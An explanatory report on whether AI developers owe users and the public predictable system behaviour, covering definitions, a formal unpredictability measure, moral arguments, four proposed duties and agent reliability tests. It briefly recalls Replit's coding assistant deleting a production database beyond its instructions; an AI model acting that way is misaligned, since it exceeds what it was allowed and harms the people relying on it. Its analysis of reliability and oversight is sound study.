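# Whether AI developers bear obligations for the predictability of their systems' behaviour

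## What does it mean for an AI system's behaviour to be predictable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, image generators and automated drivers learn most of their behaviour from data, and the organisations that train them often cannot predict what a system will do in a particular case. Whether those organisations still owe users and the public some predictability is a question for ethics and law, and partly for engineering, because it depends in part on what the available methods can achieve. The answer affects how much a company should find out before it releases a system, what it should tell its customers, which uses it should rule out, and who pays for harm that nobody expected. Some of the disagreement arises because people in the field use "predictable" in several senses.

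This report refers to five kinds of parties. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides to release it. A modifier changes someone else's model, for instance by training it further on its own data (fine-tuning). A deployer uses a model in its own product or work. The user is the person who gives the model a question or instruction, and third parties are people who are affected by the result but did not use the system. For example, a company (the developer) trains a language model, a medical-software firm (the modifier) fine-tunes it on clinical text, a pharmacy chain (the deployer) offers the result to its customers as a chatbot, and a father (the user) asks it how much fever medicine to give his daughter (the third party).

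### Why a trained model differs from ordinary software

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the instructions. If the pharmacy's old website multiplied a child's weight by a fixed number of milligrams, someone could find that line in the code and say what the page would show for a child of 14 kilograms. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that training works differently. Engineers collect data that represent the problem, choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, and run a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the data. Training gives the developer a set of these numbers, known as weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and no single one contains the dosage rule. Even people who built the system and have the code, weights and training data find it difficult or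 impossible to work out how these combine to produce a decision.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who work mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, point out that even "frozen" systems, which do not go on learning after release, can behave unpredictably. The training data may include few examples from some region of the possible inputs, and the fitted function can take almost any value there. Or the function may follow its training examples too closely (overfitting) and give wrong outputs between them. In either case, a change in the input that a person would hardly notice can abruptly change the output.

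A language model generates text piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. The software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get two different answers. The reply also depends on the conversation so far, so a question asked after ten minutes of chat may get a different answer than it would have at the start. Wording can also change the result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, study agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as editing files or changing customer records. As an example of fragile behaviour, they describe an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Reordered fields in a data file or a new date format can also cause an agent to fail.

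A system's behaviour is also harder to predict when it has many uses. A tester can check a dosage calculator against a specification of its one job, but people ask a general-purpose model for dosages, wedding speeches and tax advice. Zhou, Casares and colleagues observe in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (*Artificial Intelligence*, January 2026) that such systems have no specification to verify them against and no single task on which to measure them.

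### Exact outputs and aspects of outputs

An AI system is predictable in a useful sense if people can forecast the outcomes that matter to them, even if they cannot forecast its exact output. Hardly any generative model's exact output can be predicted, and hardly anyone would want a model whose output could be. People ask for the text of a wedding invitation because they have not written it themselves, but they would like to know beforehand whether it will be usable and inoffensive. Similarly, the passenger of a self-driving car needs to know whether she will arrive safely, not every touch of the brakes. Zhou and colleagues call the thing worth forecasting "validity", meaning any measurable outcome that someone cares about, such as correctness, safety, fairness or cost.

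The car's software has to solve the "base problem" of driving to the destination, while anyone predicting its behaviour has to solve the "alternative problem" of whether the drive will succeed. The alternative problem can be much easier. Some of the uncertainty in a journey is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from real randomness, such as another driver swerving, and study can't remove it. The rest is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing information or weak methods, and more work can reduce it. Forecasting safe arrival still involves some randomness, though arguably less than forecasting every manoeuvre.

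A sensible demand for predictability has to specify what should be predictable, such as whether an answer will be correct, whether it will be safe, or whether an agent will stay within its instructions. Replit's coding assistant did not stay within its instructions when it deleted a production database, an incident that Rabanser and colleagues recall. The demand also covers more than malfunctions. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and it includes unwanted outcomes that follow correctly from the system's design.

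### Determinism, consistency, reliability, explanation, foresight

Determinism is one of several ideas that get confused with predictability. With random sampling switched off and small arithmetic differences between machines controlled, a model returns the same output for the same input. This is useful for repeating a test, but it is little help in predicting the answer to a question nobody has asked yet. A model can also be random and still be predictable in the respect that matters, as when a chatbot words its refusal differently every time but always refuses to name a dose.

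Consistency means getting the same result over repeated runs of one task. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and compute $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent with a perfect score can still be hard to predict on a new task. If it summarises one contract properly on every run and garbles a similar contract on every run, it is fully consistent, but a lawyer still does not know how it will handle a third.

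In everyday use, reliability means how dependably a system does its task. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, a glossary based on a survey of experts, distinguish it from predictability because a system could fail predictably. Speech-recognition software that gets every word of Basque wrong, for example, is unreliable for Basque speakers, but its failure is predictable. Usage varies, however, so a company that advertises a "more reliable" model could mean different things. Rabanser and colleagues, who found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, use "reliability" as an umbrella term that covers predictability, consistency, robustness and safety. They define predictability narrowly, as whether the confidence an agent reports matches its record, so that tasks marked 80%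 succeed about 80% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) follows their usage, whereas *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses "reliability" for consistent performance over time and across repetitions.

People usually explain a system's behaviour after the event. Engineers may be able to reconstruct why a delivery robot failed to bring a parcel, but that doesn't show that anyone could have anticipated the failure. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a United Nations study of military AI, treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements, so that a system should do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons. A passenger who has noticed that her car struggles in fog can predict its failures while knowing nothing about its software. A system can also be easy to explain while its failures are hard to predict. A program that sends every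 customer complaint to the same department is very easy to explain, but predicting which complaints it will misdirect requires knowing where each one belongs, which is the sorting problem the program was meant to solve.

Foreseeability is a legal concept with its own doctrine. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated that kind of harm. Any pharmacist could have predicted that the pharmacy's chatbot would answer some dosage question wrongly, even if nobody could have predicted which one.

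### Unpredictability as a number

Zhou and colleagues define the opposite quantity, unpredictability, and they define it relative to someone who is trying to predict. The reason appears in an earlier version of their article, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023): some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method, or more thought, uncovers a pattern. Unpredictability is then the lowest expected prediction error that any predictor within a fixed budget can reach. In symbols:

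$$\mathbb{Q}(p,\mathcal{E},\mathcal{F}_b)=\min_{\hat p\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b}\;\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\substack{\langle i,s,u\rangle\sim\mathcal{E}\\ v\sim p(V\mid\langle i,s,u\rangle)}} S\big(\hat p(V\mid\langle i,s,u\rangle),\,v\big)$$

- $\mathbb{Q}$ is the unpredictability.
- $i$ is one instance (a journey, a question), $s$ is the system and $u$ the user. $\mathcal{E}$ is the distribution these triples come from, which amounts to the mix of situations in which the system operates.
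- $V$ is the aspect to forecast, for example 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for anything else, and $v$ is the value it turns out to have.
- $p$ is the true probability of each value in a given situation, and $\hat p$ is a predictor's estimate of it. The predictor may be a person, the system's own stated confidence, or a separate model trained on past successes and failures.
- $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors allowed, and $b$ is their budget: data, computing power, time, or the number of facts they may take into account.
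- $S$ is the penalty for a forecast once the result is in. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over situations and results, and $\min$ picks the predictor with the lowest average.

The penalty has to be a "strictly proper scoring rule", meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty only by stating the true probability. A simple example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

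Suppose a system succeeds at some task with probability 0.7, and the best possible predictor knows this and forecasts 0.7. The penalty is $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$ when the system succeeds and $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$ when it fails, so the average is $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$. Every other forecast has a higher average penalty; a forecast of 1.0, for example, averages 0.30. The remaining 0.21 is aleatoric, so unlimited computing power would not reduce it. For a system that succeeds with probability $p$, this remaining error is $p(1-p)$, and it determines the consistency measure because $(2p-1)^2=1-4p(1-p)$.

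Behaviour can also be hard to predict because the forecaster lacks information. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems, A to F, that are equal on the usual measure, each succeeding on 62.5% of journeys. If every trip counts simply as a success or a failure, a passenger who knows only this average and forecasts 0.625 before every trip gets a Brier score of about 0.23 with any of them. But the systems fail under different conditions. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is and car B's on how foggy it is, so a simple statistical model with one input ($b=1$) predicts either car's failures quite well. Cars C and D require both inputs ($b=2$). Cars E and F fail on winding and straight roads, in fog and in clear air, and no small model of this kind helps much. Their failures may depend on something else, or they may have no pattern.

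The description of car E as "unpredictable" should therefore specify that it is unpredictable from road and weather, using simple models. A developer who says that nobody could have predicted a failure is making a much stronger claim, that no predictor could have done so even with a large budget. The available evidence will often support only the weaker claim.

On this definition, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The constant forecast "it will fail" is always right, so its penalty is 0, which makes the minimum penalty 0 too. The same is true of a system that always succeeds. This result is mathematically correct, but it limits what one can build on predictability alone. Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that predictability should take priority over performance. Read literally, that would favour a car that never arrives over one that arrives nine times in ten.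 The objection does not apply to their more careful claim that more predictable systems are preferable when all else is equal, and in the 2023 version they look for a balance between predictability and performance. They mention two entrants in a navigation contest for AI agents, "Sparklemotion", which was more accurate, and "Juohmaru", which was much easier to predict. Which of them is better depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong turn are.

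A practical way to strike that balance is to identify the system's "validity envelope", the conditions under which one can predict that it will work. Formally, this is the largest part of $\mathcal{E}$ in which average validity is at least some threshold $\omega$ and prediction error is at most some threshold $\sigma$. Car A has a large envelope because its owner can keep it to straight roads. Car E has the same average but may have almost no envelope. Earlier work with four versions of the language model GPT-3 on data-cleaning tasks illustrates the benefit. Researchers trained a small separate model to estimate each answer's chance of being right, and withheld every case where that chance was below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures while losing 1.5% of the correct answers, and raised the share of remaining answers that were correct from 55.2% to 69.2%.

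Both thresholds are averages, which is a weakness where a rare failure does great harm. A system could stay within its envelope and still do something disastrous once in a thousand uses, unless $V$ gives disasters enough weight. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

### Predictable to whom?

Because the definition includes a budget, the same system can be more predictable to one party than to another. In the pharmacy case, the budgets are very unequal. The developer has the weights, the training data and enough computing power to run huge numbers of trials, but does not know what the pharmacy's customers will ask. The firm that fine-tuned the model knows what it added but may not know what else this changed in the model. The pharmacy sees the customers' questions and may have a contract and some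 documentation. The father has his question and whatever he has learned from using chatbots. His daughter has no way of predicting anything and did not choose to rely on the system. Fernández Llorca and colleagues build their cases (cleaning robots, delivery drones, robots in education) around people in her position, third parties who have no contract with anyone in the chain.

Ordinary users do not predict AI systems' behaviour well. Zhou and colleagues summarise experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people estimated beforehand whether an AI system would get a question right. Participants judged the system as they would judge a person. They distrusted it after one mistake on a question they thought easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard one, although neither result revealed much about its strengths. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, no better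 than answering "50%" every time, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor. People who rely on a system may therefore be unable to learn much of what can be known about it unless someone tells them.

On liability, Zhou and colleagues propose a demanding test of whether harm was predictable: whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" would have anticipated it, whatever the designers themselves knew. Under this test, $b$ depends on what diligence could have achieved, regardless of what the developer actually spent. How much diligence a developer owes is a moral and legal question, and the formula takes the answer as an input.

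### Four duties

"Developers should make their systems predictable" can mean at least four things, and the case for each is different.

A duty to predict requires developers to take reasonable steps, before releasing a system, to find out how it will behave. For the pharmacy's chatbot, that might mean asking the model dosage questions in many wordings, several times each, and recording the errors. A duty to disclose requires developers to tell others what behaviour to expect, how uncertain that expectation is, and what changes when the model changes. This second duty addresses the gap between what the developer can find out and what the father can.

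A duty to confine is an obligation not to release or use a system in settings where nobody can predict its behaviour well enough for the stakes. The pharmacy might let the chatbot answer questions about opening hours and pass every question about doses to a pharmacist. This duty makes the validity envelope a rule of conduct, with thresholds that tighten as the possible harm grows. Taddeo and colleagues argue similarly that, in national security, the higher the impact of the decisions a system supports, the greater the duty of care on those who design, develop and use it, and the lower the risk they may accept. Their reasoning seems to apply equally in other fields.

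Finally, a duty to answer is an obligation to explain, repair or compensate when a system's behaviour causes harm, whether or not anyone foresaw it. It is the only one of the four duties that can still require something of a developer who has taken every precaution, because some of the uncertainty is aleatoric and no precaution removes it.

A developer can meet one of these duties and break another. If it tests its model thoroughly but keeps the results to itself, it has met the duty to predict but not the duty to disclose. If it runs no tests and prints "answers may be wrong" under every reply, the disclosure is true, but the developer has learned nothing from it. A developer that cannot predict its model's behaviour at all can still decline to release it for medical use, or pay for the damage it causes, so an argument that defeats the duty to predict may leave the other duties in place.

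The duties to predict, disclose and confine concern what someone must do about things that have not happened yet. Blame concerns something that has happened, and it usually requires that the person brought it about freely and either knew the risk or should have known it. Suppose a developer releases a dosage chatbot untested and by luck every answer is right. The developer has failed in its duty to predict, although there is no injury to blame it for. If the developer instead tests with care, publishes the error rate and blocks dosage questions, one strangely worded question may still get through, and a child may be hurt without anyone deserving blame. The duty to answer is partly forward-looking and partly backward-looking. It takes effect only after harm, but a firm can accept it in advance, or the law can impose it, and a firm that pays for the child's treatment need not admit that it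 did anything wrong.

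## Why would developers owe anyone predictable behaviour?

At least five moral arguments support the idea that developers owe people some predictability. They are based on reliance, oversight, imposed risk, unequal knowledge and accountability. They support different duties, and some are much stronger than others.

In the example used throughout this section, a city benefits office (the deployer) puts a chatbot on its website, running on a language model that it buys from a developer. Leila has two small children, and her employer offers her more hours. She asks the chatbot whether she would keep her help with childcare costs if she accepted, and it answers that she would. She accepts. Three months later, the office stops the payments and asks for some of the money back.

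A real chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, has made a similar mistake. The UK government launched it in May 2026 to answer questions from official guidance. LBC reported in *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* that the tax expert Dan Neidle asked it whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. It replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, although the limit is £100,000.

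### Reliance

1. Whoever invites people to rely on something, knowing that they will plan around it, owes them reasonable care that they can do so safely.
2. Developers invite people to rely on their systems.
3. People can plan around a system only if they can tell which of its answers to depend on.
4. So developers owe those people enough predictability to plan with.

Legal philosophers have long made a similar argument about the state. The rule of law is the ideal that people in authority should act within established public rules and not on their own preferences. Lon Fuller gave the best-known list of requirements in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Rules should be general, public, prospective (made before the conduct they apply to), coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should follow them as declared. Joseph Raz argued that law of this kind respects people's dignity because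 it treats them as able to plan their own future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) traces the same concern to John Locke, who objected to arbitrary power largely because nobody subject to it knows what to rely on.

In their 2014 handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that algorithms taking over social functions should be "predictable to those they govern", as courts are. Judges follow earlier decisions even when they could think of better ones, a principle known as *stare decisis*. This lets people write contracts knowing how a court will treat them, though an engineer may find it baffling to tie the future to the past.

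Those last words limit the argument to systems that govern people. A system that decides Leila's claim governs her, whereas an app that writes birthday poems doesn't govern anyone. The chatbot is somewhere in between, because it only describes the rules. But even if the benefit rules met all eight of Fuller's requirements, Leila would be unable to plan if her only source was a chatbot that misstated them. She also can't take her claim to a competing benefits office. The comparison is weaker for a private product that people can easily do without, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a growing literature that extends the rule of law to private power, especially employers' power.

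Developers and deployers can print a warning, but that does not fully cancel the invitation. *Government launches AI chatbot*, by Which?, reports that GOV.UK Chat carries an "experimental" label and warns throughout that AI can make mistakes. Each answer also encourages the user to check the linked guidance. But the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, in *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, advertised "clear, reliable answers instantly" instead of a search through those same pages. People who do all the recommended checking lose much of what the advertisement offered. The warning is also too general to plan with, because "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer and gives Leila no reason to check one in particular. If she knew that the chatbot often got income limits wrong, she could phone about that one question.

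A better objection is that the developer never invited Leila to do anything. It sold a model to the office, and the office invited her. This seems right if the developer sold a general-purpose model and said nothing about benefits. It is less convincing if the developer marketed the model for public services, since it then knew who would rely on the answers. Either way, the developer invited the office to rely on the model.

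If the reliance argument succeeds, it supports a duty to disclose, owed first to the office and through it to claimants. Telling only the office would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret law can still guide officials, and that laws must be public for the citizens' sake. The argument also gives some support to a duty to answer, because Leila lost money by doing what she had been encouraged to do.

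### Oversight

1. Where a system's errors can do serious harm, someone must be able to catch and correct them.
2. Supervisors can't check everything, so they need to know where errors are likely.
3. They can know this only if someone can anticipate where the system fails.
4. So nobody should put such a system to use unless its supervisors can anticipate its failures well enough.

Zhou and colleagues describe control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time, and they treat predictability as a precondition for it. They warn that putting a person "in the loop" may otherwise create a false sense of security.

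Suppose, for example, that the office's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month, one answer in ten is wrong, and staff have time to check 500. If they choose at random, they will find about 50 of the 5,000 errors. Now suppose the developer's tests have shown that half of the errors concern changes in income, though only a tenth of the questions do. Half of the answers on that subject are then wrong, so 500 checks there will find about 250 errors. Knowing where the errors are concentrated lets the staff find five times as many with the same number of checks.

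A caseworker could supervise a system without predicting its mistakes by reading every answer before it goes out. That works for a small number of formal letters, but it wouldn't work for a chatbot that the office bought to reduce the number of calls. It also assumes that the caseworker recognises a wrong answer, and she may have reasons to let one pass even if she does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that an official who will personally take the blame if an override goes wrong would much rather leave a difficult decision to the machine. A caseworker who can point to a known weakness in the system has a better defence for overriding it.

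Bostrom and Yudkowsky's own chapter raises a more serious problem. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. But they were justifiably confident that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the same of more general systems, whose specific behaviour "may not be predictable apart from its safety", even when the programmers do everything right. They imagine an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly but promises that it is very safe. They think we may have to accept such assurances, provided we can tell a trustworthy one from wishful thinking.

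This is a good objection to the view that supervisors must foresee each step. But the Deep Blue team could predict what mattered to them, which was whether the machine would win, and a benefits office needs to be able to predict the outcomes that matter when it uses a chatbot. The oversight argument therefore still applies to outcomes. It supports a duty to predict, because someone has to do the testing, and a duty to confine the system wherever testing doesn't let supervisors predict the outcome. A developer also has to share its findings with the supervisors, who usually work for someone else.

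### Imposed risk

1. It is wrong to expose people to a risk of serious harm that they have not accepted, unless one has taken reasonable steps to find out how large the risk is and to keep it within acceptable limits.
2. Releasing an AI system for consequential uses exposes people to such risks.
3. Finding out how large the risks are means predicting how the system will behave.
4. So developers must take reasonable steps to predict how it will behave before they release it, and must limit its use where the risk is too high or remains unknown.

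This argument doesn't depend on any invitation or contract, which makes it the best of the five for people like Leila's children. They never used the chatbot, but they may lose their nursery places because of it.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, ask whether each person connected with a system makes decisions about the risk, benefits from it, or is exposed to it. One person can play several of these roles. The developer decides and benefits, the office decides some things, benefits, and is exposed to complaints, and the children are only exposed. Douglas and colleagues say that people who cannot influence such decisions depend on those who can, and that this dependence puts them at risk of domination. They take the term from republican political theory, where it means being at the mercy of someone else's choices without having a say in them. They also distinguish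 wrongs from harms. A reckless driver who hits nobody, for example, may still have wronged the people on the road without harming them.

One objection is that everyone imposes risks on strangers all the time, whether by driving, practising medicine or lighting a barbecue. If each person at risk could veto the activity, hardly anything would be allowed. The office could add that its chatbot probably lowers the total risk, since people who give up after an hour on the phone also lose benefits.

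The veto is a problem only for views that require consent, and premise 1 requires care instead. The point about total risk is stronger and may well be true, but it is itself a prediction about how the chatbot will behave, so a developer can't use it to excuse a lack of testing. A lower total can also hide a higher risk for some people. In early 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested several language models with more than 22,000 prompts about public services. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but quality varied a lot, especially on specialised or less common questions. According to one model's answer, a person caring for an orphan could get Guardian's Allowance only as the guardian of a child who had died. People in unusual family circumstances may therefore face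 a much higher risk than the average, and they often have less money to absorb a mistake.

The argument supports the duties to predict and to confine more firmly than the other arguments do. It also supports a duty to answer for the risk that remains after reasonable precautions, at least where the people exposed to it get little or none of the benefit. If the developer and the office profit from the chatbot while Leila's children suffer from some of its errors, it seems fair that they should pay for repairs out of those profits.

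### Unequal knowledge

1. Someone who supplies a product, and who knows or can easily find out about a danger that the people affected cannot discover for themselves, should find out and tell them.
2. Developers can test their systems on a large scale, and users cannot.
3. So developers should test their systems and tell users what behaviour to expect.

Leila will see only one answer to her question. If she asked again in different words and got a conflicting answer, she wouldn't know which to believe. The way the chatbot answers won't help her much either, since the Open Data Institute found that the models rarely responded that they didn't know something.

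Users may not notice how little they can predict. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a six-item questionnaire that measures how well people feel they can predict a system, and compares this feeling with their accuracy. In one study, 200 people predicted the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of a text. Showing them explanations of the program's decisions changed how predictable it felt but not how accurately they predicted it. Making the program more random made their predictions worse without making it feel less predictable. People who trusted the program more also tended to predict it less well. The participants were online crowdworkers judging a simple classifier, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a benefits chatbot. The gap between feeling and accuracy is still a concern, because a chatbot user is hardly better placed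 to notice it.

But the developer doesn't know the city's benefit rules or what residents ask, and the office knows both. Outsiders can also test the systems, as the Open Data Institute did without help from inside the companies. So it may seem arbitrary to single out the developer as the party that knows.

That objection is correct about local knowledge, so premise 2 needs to be weakened somewhat. The office is better placed to check answers about its own rules, but only the developer knows what went into the training data, what other customers have reported and what the next version will change. Each firm should therefore find out and pass on what it can discover more easily than the others. Claimants are at the end of this chain however the firms divide the work, and Leila can't do the testing for either firm.

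If the argument works, it supports the duties to predict and to disclose, and it affects what counts as disclosure. The explanations in Schuff and colleagues' study would have satisfied a rule that only required explanations, but they did not help anyone predict better, which is the purpose of disclosure. A developer could test its notices in the same way, by checking whether people who read them make better predictions than people who don't.

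### Accountability

1. Holding someone to account for a system's behaviour means comparing that behaviour with an expectation.
2. The comparison is fair only if the expectation existed beforehand. Otherwise critics can invent a standard after the event, and so can the developer.
3. Nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line, so the code contains no expectation to compare it with.
4. So developers should say in advance how their systems will behave.

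Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry that AI will make it harder to find the person responsible. Bureaucrats already avoid blame by following procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody is held responsible, and deferring to a machine's impartial verdict could make avoiding blame even easier. In a talk and interview covered by InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson argues that the purpose of transparency is accountability. Nobody is going to audit each neuron of a network, so auditors examine the process by asking what the tests were and how the company knew the product was ready for release. Those questions are much easier to answer if the company wrote down beforehand what it expected.

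However, people often hold each other to account without a prior statement. A restaurant that poisons its guests can't defend itself by pointing out that the menu never promised safe food, because everyone already expects food to be safe. Premise 3 leaves out such general standards of care. Making accountability depend on statements is also dangerous, because a developer who stated very little would have little to answer for.

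This seems the weakest of the five arguments as it stands, because some failures are unacceptable whatever the developer announced. Advance statements matter more when failure is a matter of degree. Which? reported that GOV.UK Chat was 90% accurate in its final testing. Whether one incomplete or wrong answer in ten is acceptable depends on what the government says people should use the chatbot for, and critics can argue about the figure only because someone published it. Advance statements also protect developers, for the same reason that Fuller wanted laws to be prospective. A company that stated an error rate and kept to it can object if someone later applies a stricter standard.

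So the argument supports a duty to disclose expected behaviour, and disclosure makes a duty to answer easier to enforce. But a duty to answer can exist without disclosure, and a developer shouldn't be able to escape it by keeping quiet.

### Is surprise part of the point?

Three objections apply to all five arguments. One is that many people use AI because they can't predict what it will produce. Zhou and colleagues list original, unpredictable output among the motives for using such systems, and a participant in Schuff and colleagues' research wanted AI to be "just unpredictable enough and in the right way".

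Most of the reply follows from the participant's phrase "in the right way". Leila may enjoy fresh explanations from a chatbot, but she does not want a surprise about her income limit.

Some cases are harder because the surprising behaviour is also the risky behaviour. Suppose the chatbot suggests a combination of benefits that no caseworker had thought of. This might be the most useful suggestion Leila ever gets from it, or it might be made up. Banning such suggestions would deprive her of the useful ones, but letting her act on them unchecked would be reckless. The office could have a caseworker review each unusual suggestion before Leila relies on it, which would make the effects on her predictable even if the suggestions themselves are not.

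### Human professionals are unpredictable too

Nobody can forecast exactly what a caseworker will tell Leila, and caseworkers make mistakes. We ask them to be careful but don't expect them to be predictable. LBC reported that Ian Murray, the minister responsible for GOV.UK Chat, called it "much more accurate than the human context". If he is right, it may seem odd to demand more of the chatbot than of caseworkers.

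Anyone who compares developers' obligations to the rule of law has to accept that the law also leaves room for judgement. Some legal norms are precise rules, such as a numerical speed limit, and others are standards, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Standards are harder to predict, but they let people respond to circumstances nobody listed in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who defended official discretion as a way of doing justice in individual cases, and Jeremy Waldron, who doubts that predictability is all there is to the rule of law.

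But professionals are more predictable than the objection suggests. They pass examinations and follow guidelines, and judges follow precedent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky include predictability among the criteria that already apply to humans who perform social functions. Most people have also had a lifetime of practice in guessing what other people know, and the experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this practice misleads them about AI. A chatbot's mistakes can also affect more people. If one caseworker misunderstands the childcare rule, her own clients suffer until a colleague notices, but a chatbot that gets the rule wrong may repeat the error to everyone in Leila's position on the same day.

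Murray's comparison could still be correct on average, and that would be a strong reason to use the chatbot. To find out, someone has to ask the chatbot and staff the same questions, as a duty to predict would require.

The objection is right that we ask professionals for care, and care is probably the right thing to ask of developers too. A model can't owe anyone care, so the obligation has to fall on the people and firms behind it. In her interview with InfoQ, Bryson places it on the company as a whole and rejects the idea that individual programmers should carry it as doctors do. For a company that sells a trained model, taking care largely means finding out what the model does. The company must make that effort, but it doesn't have to guarantee that the model will never surprise anyone.

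### Nobody can be obliged to do the impossible

If nobody can predict what a model will say, nobody can have a duty to predict it. Fuller's list supports developers on this point, because one of his eight ways of failing to make law is to require the impossible. Douglas and colleagues accept that developers cannot predict a model's output.

The objection rules out a duty to foresee every output, but developers could still have a duty to take reasonable steps such as testing, which they can do even if it doesn't reveal everything. How much tests can reveal is an empirical question, and the answer is different for average error rates than for single replies.

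It also doesn't affect the duty to confine. Bryson puts this duty bluntly, saying that companies that can't tell whether the outputs are okay had better not deliver the product. A small example is GOV.UK Chat, which has no translation feature because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate, as Which? reports.

Confinement in this case disadvantages people who read little English. They may have to manage with the telephone, when a translation that was right nine times in ten might have served them better. So a duty to confine has to depend on how bad the errors would be and on what people would use instead, rather than treat every doubt as a reason to hold a system back.

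A firm also still has a duty to answer for damage it could not have foreseen, since it can pay for that damage. Its ignorance may matter much more to whether it deserves blame.

### Is predictability owed for itself?

If the office's system rejected every claim from people without a fixed address, its behaviour would be predictable but unjust. Clear and consistently applied laws have also upheld slavery and apartheid. Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife more effective for both good and bad purposes. On this view, the value of predictability depends on what it helps people to do.

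Fuller thought that judging people by unpublished or retrospective rules shows indifference to their ability to direct their own lives, and that this is an affront even if the verdict is right. Suppose two benefits systems pay the same people the same amounts, but claimants can predict only the first system's decisions. Claimants in the second system still seem to have grounds for complaint, because they couldn't plan on the money and nobody treated them as people who might want to.

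For most products, developers probably owe predictability only as a means to safety and honest dealing. When a system exercises power over people who cannot go elsewhere, predictability is probably also part of treating them fairly.

When predictability is only a means to an end, something else can sometimes replace it. The office could promise to honour whatever its chatbot tells claimants, so that Leila would keep her payments for those three months even though the answer was wrong. She could then plan with confidence, even though the chatbot would be no more predictable. The promise protects her because her loss is money, which the office can repay. It would do much less for a patient who took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, and in such cases protection has to come mostly from the duties to predict and to confine.

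## How well can the behaviour of current systems be predicted?

The reasonable scope of a duty to predict depends on what prediction can achieve. For current systems, this varies greatly with who is predicting and what they want to know. A developer can estimate fairly well how often a chatbot will misbehave in a familiar way over millions of conversations. A customer has much less information for predicting whether an AI agent will get a particular job right. Even developers still have only weak methods for predicting failures so rare that no test is likely to contain one.

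### Repeating the same task

A travel agency that uses an AI agent to handle changes and refunds would like to know which requests it can leave to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues tested something close to this situation with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in an airline's customer service, where it talks to simulated customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

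Every model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions the way hurried people type them, with typos and abbreviations. They also injected faults into about a fifth of the calls to outside tools and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, they asked the model how confident it was that it had succeeded. They computed twelve metrics from the results: four for consistency, three for robustness, three for predictability and two for safety.

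Their measure of outcome consistency is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task. An even split between success and failure scores 0, and a task that the agent gets right nine times in ten scores $(2\times0.9-1)^2=0.64$. That score is less harsh than it may look, because an agent with a 90% success rate has only a 59% chance of handling five such requests in a row without a mistake. With five runs per task, a single failure lowers the task's score from 1 to 0.36.

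Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports model accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate model has a consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the more accurate models, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. The Princeton team switched off random sampling wherever a provider allowed it, but the same request still led to different results, for reasons such as tiny arithmetic differences that vary with server load.

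Rewording the instructions also affected performance. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but the model most sensitive to wording succeeded about a quarter less often when the instructions were sloppy. This is a problem for the travel agency, because its customers will not phrase their requests the way its staff did when testing the agent.

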